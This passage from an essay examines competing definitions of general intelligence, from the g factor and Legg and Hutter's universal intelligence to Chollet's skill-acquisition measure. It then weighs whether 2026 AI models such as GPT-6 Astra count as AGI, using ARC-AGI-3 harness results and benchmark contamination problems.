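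The remark about a tiny fraction of functions is correct, but nothing finite could be general by that standard. Better evidence comes from tasks that people do badly even though they have real patterns. One of the paper's examples is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. The sequence largely determines the shape, so there is a pattern to learn, but nobody can tell the shape of an unfamiliar protein by looking at its sequence. This supports LeCun's view that human abilities have gaps, including in useful areas. It doesn't support his suggestion that people cannot imagine the problems they are missing, since biologists had worked on this one for decades.

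The paper also argues that a specialist will beat a generalist with the same resources, so the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. It cites the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem does not show this, because specialists do no better than anyone else when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The argument from limited resources is more sensible, though the paper accepts that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. A generalist also doesn't have to beat every specialist to be general, just as a family doctor doesn't have to operate as well as a surgeon.

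"General" therefore has to mean general over some range of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise argues that any claim about general learning assumes a particular distribution of tasks, even if nobody states it. This is compatible with the argument for AGI, because premise 5 already specifies the range by requiring a machine to do as well as humans on the tasks that humans can do. If LeCun is right, premise 4 should be that humans have a broad but uneven set of abilities, and a machine with an equally broad set would still be possible.

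### Universal explainers

Deutsch thinks people are universal in another way. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls humans universal explainers, meaning they can come to understand anything that can be explained. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create them by guessing and then criticising their guesses.

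The washing-machine chip is a universal machine because it can run whatever program someone gives it, but it is not a universal explainer because it doesn't come up with ideas of its own. Deutsch also draws nearly the opposite lesson from chess to LeCun's. He says that chess programs have improved since Turing's first design in 1948 by increasingly restricting their search to promising moves, whereas a person can choose an interesting move over a winning one, invent a new game or refuse to play. Deutsch considers this openness more important than playing strength.

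Deutsch concludes that no AGI could surpass us as we surpass insects. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", apart from differences in speed and memory that technology can remove. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human minds, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies in his book that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers will help, as pencil and paper already do. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that the world is inexplicable, which he considers an appeal to the supernatural.

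That last step doesn't follow. Quantum theory is not supernatural just because chimpanzees can't understand it, and another kind of mind could likewise explain things that we never could. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees don't create explanations at all, and that anything that does can in principle create any explanation. His claim is a conjecture, and it is hard to test because people could not easily recognise an explanation they were unable to think of.

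Emulating a thought is also different from understanding it. A woman doing one operation a second with a pencil would need about 32 million years to work through one second of a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. She would get the machine's answer, but she might understand it no better than the man in Searle's room understands Chinese. A faster computer on her desk would get her the answer sooner, but she still wouldn't have had the thought herself. If engineers could build the extra memory and speed into her brain, she might understand it, but then Deutsch's claim would be about enhanced people rather than people as they are.

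Differences in speed and memory may matter even for explanations that people could follow in principle. The Lean version of Alpöge and Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than 16 years. Deutsch could reasonably say that such a proof is not an explanation and that a shorter one may exist, but nobody has shown that everything that can be explained has an explanation short enough to follow in a human lifetime.

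Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This gives a reason to expect limits but doesn't show where they are, since physicists nonetheless understand a good deal about black holes. It is also unclear what a limit would consist of. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) ask what it means to call humans "cognitively closed" to part of the world, and argue for distinguishing several kinds of limit. For instance, people can't picture a four-dimensional cube, but they can calculate how many corners it has.

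Prehistory is a problem for Deutsch's view, because he believes people already had this ability during hundreds of thousands of years in which they invented almost nothing. He attributes this to cultures that trained children never to depart from tradition. That may be part of the explanation, but he offers little direct evidence for it. Another possibility is that much of what looks like the generality of a single brain depends on writing, schools and other people's discoveries.

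Putnam's result is less of a problem for Deutsch than for Hassabis. A woman faced with the string that always contradicts her predictions might eventually guess the correct explanation, but she still couldn't predict the next digit.

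## Definitions of general intelligence, each tested on humans

Definitions of general intelligence differ in the range of tasks they cover and in how well a system has to do them. Some set a standard that nearly every adult meets, while others set one that no individual has ever met. We can therefore ask whether an ordinary person would meet each definition, and whether any finite algorithm could. If premise 1 is true and an algorithm can do human thinking, an algorithm can meet any standard that people meet by thinking.

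### The g factor

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He suggested that a single factor of general intelligence, *g*, explained this. Suppose that scores for vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation all correlate with one another at 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single factor that correlates with each test at 0.7 would account for all three correlations, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

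*g* summarises differences among people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no *g*, but nobody would be any less intelligent. An IQ score is also relative, since it compares a person with a group whose average the testers set at 100. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that this would work badly for machines, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average would keep moving as technology improved.

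Intelligence tests also rely on the fact that people who can solve the puzzles can usually do many other things. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in the tests but could do nothing else. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, says that in such cases the developers have solved the problems and the program merely records their solution.

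Selmer Bringsjord and a colleague define an agent as intelligent if and only if it does extremely well on every recognised test of human intelligence. Most people would not meet this definition, since hardly anyone excels at every test. A finite algorithm could meet it, because a fixed set of tests has a finite set of good answers, which a program could store.

### Universal intelligence

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter wanted a measure that did not refer to people at all. They summed up about 70 existing definitions by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this into a formula:

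Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action in light of everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a program can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
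- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. It depends on which universal machine runs the program, so someone has to choose a "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's total score.

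The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should expect simple patterns to continue, even though they sometimes don't. In one of their examples, a man points to banknotes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, so after a dozen rounds an intelligent player always says yes. In the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might survive, but the player who notices patterns will do better across many environments.

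Suppose there are only two environments, an alternation game and chess. In the alternation game, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The shortest description of this game is 3 bits long and that of chess is 10 bits (realistic programs would be longer), so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. Suppose also that there are two agents. One learns simple patterns but plays chess badly, and the other is a chess program.

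| Agent | V in alternation game | V in chess | Υ on first machine | Υ on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1001 | 0.0133 |
| Chess program | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0259 | 0.1127 |

On the first machine, the learner scores 0.8/8 + 0.1/1024, or about 0.1001, nearly four times as much as the chess program. The second machine has the rules of chess built in, so describing chess takes 3 bits and describing the alternation game takes 10. This swaps the weights, so the chess program scores more than eight times as much as the learner, although neither agent has changed.

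Any universal machine can simulate any other, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. Here that number is 7, enough to change a weight by a factor of 128. Legg and Hutter knew the ranking could change but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the choice of reference machine is unrestricted, any agent that follows an algorithm, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, with one reference machine, doing nothing is almost the best possible strategy.

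The reverse can happen to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score by taking every computable environment into account. Suppose that AIXI, built for one reference machine, always starts with a certain action. An environment could give no reward forever after that action and the maximum forever after any other first action. If a second reference machine gave this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI would score at most 0.001 on that machine, and any agent that starts differently would score at least 0.999.

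These machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter knew of no principled way to exclude them. Requiring a machine that needs only a short program to imitate some standard machine would still leave us to choose the standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity used to weight those environments.

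This definition has no pass mark, so people neither pass nor fail it. Legg and Hutter did not know what a person would score. They suggested that the score might not be very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

No algorithm can get the maximum score, because AIXI's choices are uncomputable, but Leike and Hutter prove that algorithms can get as close to it as anyone likes. In their version of the measure, distant rewards count for very little, so a program can store AIXI's choices for a large number of steps and do anything after that. Since some algorithm can nearly match any agent's score, a high human score could show only that people beat the machines anyone can build. It could not prove that something uncomputable goes on in people, although Legg and Hutter suggest that a score above the limit for feasible machines would.

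The measure is also hard to use in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only "asymptotically computable", which means a program can keep improving its estimate of the score but never finishes calculating it.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet, who devised the ARC grid puzzles, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or more training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some averaging, a system's score on each task is

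value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. "Value" is how much we care about the task. The last three quantities refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose that program is 100 bits long.

- **Priors** are the share of the program that the system contains before training. If it already has 40 of the 100 bits, this is 0.4.
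- **Experience** is the relevant new information the system receives in training, as a share of the same 100 bits. A slow learner may need the same information several times, and every repetition it needs counts.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the program that would still be missing if we combined what the system started with and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. It is high when the real task differs a lot from the practice.

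Here are three systems that end up equally skilled at a task, with value times skill equal to 1:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third system scores zero no matter how well it performs, because its developers left nothing for it to work out. A giant table of stored answers would score about as low, even though it could pass any fixed test.

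People count as generally intelligent under Chollet's definition because he deliberately chose human tasks as the range it covers. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savannah and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but they would die almost anywhere else in the universe. He thinks human minds are specialised in much the same way. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

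The definition doesn't exclude algorithms, and Chollet sees no reason to treat human efficiency as the upper limit. The algorithmic quantities in the formula can't be computed, so he built the ARC puzzles as a practical test. He meant them to assume only what he believes people know from birth, such as that objects don't vanish and that two things and one more make three.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all the word means. An eighty-year-old judge may be slow to learn new software and still write excellent judgments, and most people would call her highly intelligent because of those judgments.

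### Limited resources and particular bodies

The AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence in 1995 as an information-processing agent's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". People do this when they find their way across an unfamiliar city before the shops close. AIXI does not qualify, because it needs unlimited computing power.

Legg and Hutter object that Wang's definition need not mention limited resources if they are unavoidable, and that if they are avoidable, it would be odd to deny that an immensely powerful machine was intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. The rat example is a fair objection to dividing ability by brain size, but Wang's definition only requires an agent to cope with limits. Wang also designed a reasoning program, NARS, to work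 under such limits, so his definition is clearly meant to include algorithms. As a definition of *general* intelligence, it is weak because it does not specify how wide a range of situations an agent must handle, and an ordinary rat also adapts with limited knowledge and resources.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, prefers Wang's approach because he thinks Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of software. Whether a program succeeds also depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment that determines what counts as success. If the program is *f*₁, the hardware *f*₂ and the environment *f*₃, the result is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), and changing *f*₂ or *f*₃ can change it completely.

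Suppose two robots run the same program, but one has the wires to its left and right wheels swapped. One robot reaches its charger and the other drives into a wall. We can't say how well the program steers without specifying the robot. Bennett calls the belief in a purely software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes's idea that the pineal gland connects mind and body. Leike and Hutter's result is the extreme case, because the choice of reference machine, like the wiring, affects how well a program does, and can make any program appear highly intelligent.

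Bennett proposes describing software, hardware and environment together. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. He counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan and carry out useful experiments. Scientists pass by definition, and other people presumably pass if the standard is what they could learn to do. An algorithm could pass only as part of a machine that can act on the world. This doesn't weaken the argument for AGI, since premise 5 is about what a machine can do, and a machine includes hardware. His criticism matters most for ranking programs in the abstract, because in an actual test the hardware and tasks are already fixed.

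### People as the yardstick

Most other definitions use human performance as the standard, but "human-level" could mean the level of a typical person, of the best person in each field, or of all people together.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels that rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Morris's group put the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", while the next level, "Competent AGI", matches what most people had previously meant by AGI. A Competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks, where "skilled adults" means people who have the skill that each task requires. Hardly any individual would meet this standard if it were applied strictly.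 An average lawyer, for example, would reach it in law but probably miss it in bookkeeping, programming and Korean translation.

OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No person meets this standard. The best surgeon does not outperform electricians at wiring houses, and most people do not outperform others even at their own jobs. A finite algorithm could meet the standard if premise 1 is true. A very wasteful but still finite program could contain a simulation of an excellent worker from each occupation and run whichever one the job required, at higher speed, with robots for the physical work.

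Google DeepMind's Hassabis has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". If "humans" means people collectively, no individual meets this definition either.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoid the ambiguity by choosing one kind of person. They define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult, and explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such adults. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups on the basis of about a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10 per cent each:

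- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability divides into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, each of which counts for 2 per cent of the score. The sample questions range from whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread to the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride. Anyone can give the tasks to an AI and judge the answers by hand. Only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities in the human model. They say they wanted to test the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or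 limbs.

Many well-educated adults would not score 100 per cent. Few remember the shape of sulphur tetrafluoride. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard in each of the ten abilities would meet all ten only 35 per cent of the time if the chances were independent, though the true figure would be higher because *g* makes the abilities correlate. A deaf adult could lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing without lacking general intelligence. The test measures how closely a system resembles a typical educated person, and a mind with different strengths could be equally general.

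Critics have focused on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding them up lets great strength in one ability hide the absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new could be called generally intelligent. Such a system could score up to 90 per cent. This is a good reason not to read 90 per cent as almost generally intelligent, but it doesn't affect the definition, which requires 100 per cent.

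Reynolds's question is also hard to answer for humans. Some patients with severe amnesia form almost no new memories of events, yet they reason and converse well. Their loss is serious and would make most jobs hard to hold down. But many people would still call them generally intelligent, so the ordinary use of the term does not settle whether long-term memory is essential.

### The charge that the definitions fail

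Goldfeder and colleagues, whose paper came out of LeCun's dispute with Hassabis, sort definitions of general intelligence by two questions. The first is whether an AI must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

People have a much better claim to be general learners than general performers. Most adults cannot fly a helicopter, speak Finnish or remove an appendix, but they could probably have learned any one of these. Even as learners, people are limited, because nobody has time to learn everything.

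Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be consistent, feasible and measurable, and conclude that all the main ones fail. They call Chollet's, Hassabis's and Hendrycks's definitions inconsistent because a definition limited to human tasks is not general. But "general" can mean broad without meaning universal, as in a general store, which does not sell everything. They expect critics to call this a quarrel about words, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a field, since calling humans general may lead researchers to aim too low. That is a sensible reason to want a better name, but it does not show that the definitions are inconsistent.

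They call both Legg and Hutter's definition and DeepMind's infeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform strongly on so many tasks. This is partly right about Legg and Hutter's definition. A finite program could not reach the maximum score. It could come close by storing AIXI's choices for enough steps, but nobody could build such a program. However, the definition does not require any particular score. The objection is much weaker against DeepMind's definition, which requires human-level performance over a wide range of tasks. People collectively achieve this already with finite brains, so finite resources must be enough.

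One objection to OpenAI's definition is that it is unmeasurable because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing. Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation, since the goods people buy keep changing, so they price a sample of goods and update the sample. Researchers could likewise test a system on a sample of jobs, weighted by how much employers pay for them. This would give an approximate measurement that would need regular revision.

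Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns. They say Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they do not call this intelligence general and do not want to measure progress against people.

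No human could qualify, since nobody exceeds humans at everything. Nothing could exceed people at noughts and crosses except in speed, because a careful adult already plays it perfectly. The proposal's requirement of measurability is also hard to meet, because learning speed depends on the task. Testers would still need a sample of tasks, and the paper leaves open what makes a task useful. Still, the emphasis on learning is an improvement for anyone who cares how a system will handle tasks it hasn't been tested on.

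### No single scale

The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), thinks the search for a definition of intelligence is misguided. He regards "intelligent", like "moral" or "rational", as a word for evaluating how someone thinks or acts. What counts as intelligent depends on the context, and someone may be poor at logic but very good at understanding other people. On his view, we can study human mental abilities, but intelligence has no hidden nature for science to discover, and there is no single scale from a bacterium up to David Chalmers. He concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

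Aguilera Briones similarly argues that definitions of AGI contain judgments about which achievements matter, so better evidence about what machines can do will not end the disagreement by itself.

Crane is probably right that there is no single natural scale. The toy example supports him, because the ranking of the two agents depended on the choice of reference machine, and nothing about the agents determined that choice. But we don't always need a scale to make a comparison. If one machine does better than another at every task on a list, it is better over that list however we weight the tasks. Premise 5 requires only this kind of comparison, because it is about whether a machine does as well as humans over the same range of tasks.

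For the same reason, his conclusion about superintelligence does not follow. Even if intelligence had no scale, it would be useful to have a word for a machine that outperformed every person at nearly every mental task. Evaluative words can also have testable uses. For example, people can check whether a chess move is good.

### The definitions side by side

Several of the answers in the last column depend on premise 1.

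| Definition | Would a person pass? | Could any finite algorithm pass? |
|---|---|---|
| *g* factor | It has no pass mark and compares people with one another | It does not apply directly to machines |
| Excelling at every validated intelligence test | Hardly anyone | Yes, even by storing the answers |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | It has no pass mark, and the human score is unknown | It could approach the maximum score but never reach it |
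| Efficient skill acquisition (Chollet) | Yes, over human tasks | Yes, if premise 1 is true, but not by storing answers |
| Adapting with limited knowledge and resources (Wang) | Yes, and so would a rat | Yes |
| Adapting as generally as a human scientist (Bennett) | Scientists, by definition | Yes, if premise 1 is true, as part of a machine that can act |
| "Competent AGI" (DeepMind) | Hardly anyone, taken strictly | Yes, if premise 1 is true |
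| Outperforming humans at most valuable work (OpenAI) | No | Yes, if premise 1 is true, with robots for physical work |
| Matching a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Some well-educated adults, though many would miss full marks | Yes, if premise 1 is true |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | No | Unclear until someone defines which tasks are useful |

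## Whether the AI systems of 2026 count as generally intelligent

The leading AI systems of 2026 meet some definitions of AGI but not others. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He distinguishes generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the early language models were barely articulate but could attempt tasks nobody had trained them for. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, says today's models don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

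Agüera y Arcas and Bach are describing the same machines, but Agüera y Arcas judges them by how many kinds of task they can attempt, while Bach, like Chollet, judges them by how efficiently they learn those tasks.

### The case that AGI is already here

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Their criterion requires both breadth (ability in areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those areas).

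Johnson, writing for the university, reports that they reject four common requirements for general intelligence: that a system be perfect, master every task, work as people do, and surpass people. No individual human meets the first two. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

The four scholars sort their evidence into three tiers and say models have reached the first two. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the real humans for human. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve.

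They also answer several objections. Models make things up, but people have false memories and biases, and we still call them intelligent. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent. Companies may require perfect reliability or instant learning before they call a system AGI, but those are standards for a product, and nobody applies them to people.

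Hawking had learned about the world with a working body, so his example shows that a mind can continue without much movement, but not that one could develop that way. Still, the criterion concerns what a system can do now, regardless of how it gained that ability.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, is not persuaded that current models qualify. He told Musser that OpenAI's newest model only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, since a machine could be as intelligent as Goertzel without doing anything he can't. A better reply to Chen and his colleagues is that exams and olympiads last a few hours. People can also spend months learning a job, an ability the three tiers barely cover.

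### Huang, Brockman and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model Goertzel was using, on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and in the same post he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra (The Next Web, 2026).

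Neither man tied his claim to a definition or a test. In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he didn't mention that definition in September (Fortune, 2026). *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved.

The charter of OpenAI, Brockman's company, defines general intelligence as outperforming humans at most valuable work. OpenAI has a test of professional tasks called GDPval, but it reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). In November the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*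 (Hong, 2026). One research group's work is a tiny sample of the economy, but a system that outperformed people at most valuable work would probably have done better, so these models do not seem to meet the charter's definition.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, in which case Astra fails any definition of general intelligence that requires a machine to match every human ability. Such gaps matter much less under Chen's criterion, which allows for them.

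### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. These range from Turing's imitation game to Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. The society found that none of these tests is generally accepted. Astra had strong results in some areas, such as 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, and middling ones in others, such as 41.4 per cent on a test of automating office work. For some tests, including the imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra on some abilities.

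The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, which only formalised and checked the proof.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had set for a bet. They agreed that completing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

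Some of these tasks look within reach, given Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof. But three of the ten require a book worthy of a Pulitzer, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and someone who did the other seven perfectly would still fail. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, which is fair. Nearly every human would fail too, so although passing would be impressive evidence of general intelligence, failing would be little evidence against it.

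### One model, two scores

Astra's most cited result came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series Chollet began. The player faces an unfamiliar game on a grid, with no instructions, and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the player's score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with the median among the people who finished that level. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48 per cent, so a perfect score is well above what an ordinary person achieves.

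A language model needs a surrounding program, called a harness, to show it the screen, pass on its moves and control how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider adapter.

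Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives similar pairs of scores for later models. The adapter figure below for Claude Fable 5.2, 97.7 per cent, comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and was presumably measured with the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

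Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard harness and third with the adapter. This is a real example of the problem Bennett sees in ranking programs in the abstract.

OpenAI had seen the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

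With the standard harness, Astra is much like Turing's forgetful clerk, who relies on a note to carry on. Its notes evidently weren't good enough to replace its earlier thinking, though thinking harder helped make up for the loss. Its score rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, while with the adapter it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

So it makes little sense to ask how well the algorithm plays apart from its memory. A Turing machine's table computes nothing without a tape, and the two scores belong to different systems that contain the same model. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because the organisation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people. A person playing the game remembers what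 she was thinking a moment ago, and she would presumably do much worse if she forgot her reasoning after every move, even if she kept notes.

A system can also use memory outside the model to learn. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files that it consults later, without ever adjusting its network on the test games. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. This partly answers Reynolds's worry about systems that cannot retain anything new, although notes about one game fall far short of years of experience.

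### Why a full score is not proof

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games for testing AI systems, it said that a full score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and fit on a small grid, unlike most of what people learn to do. The organisation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test whether machines can invent new ideas.

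Whether Astra learns "as efficiently" as people also depends on how efficiency is measured. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so by that measure it learned faster than people. It did far worse on cost, since its 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted. Bach would also count the enormous amount of text Astra was trained on.

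### Contaminated and flawed tests

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, think benchmark scores are weak evidence of ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored close to 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions were in the models' training data. On a newer test that included unpublished code, leading models scored about 23 per cent at first, though Landgrebe and Smith accept that the newer problems were also harder.

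OpenAI's staff also examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. These flaws are a good reason to distrust the benchmark, but some of them were tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are.

Nearly all the other problems raise scores. When researchers hid incorrect options in multiple-choice questions, some models could guess them, which is hard to do without having seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in every setting. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best. Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

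Contamination cannot explain every result, however. No training data could have contained the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example. Contamination is harder to rule out for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it used to score Astra, but earlier OpenAI models had played them through OpenAI's servers, so a leak is conceivable. The public contest is a better check, because entrants' programs ran without internet access. The winner still scored 72.56 per cent, well above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

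The contest adds to the evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on unfamiliar material. It does not show that the models have broad abilities, because grid games, like proofs, have exact rules and results that a computer can check. The models fell short on Epoch's office tasks, which are messier. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that bad benchmarks do not show that an ability is absent.

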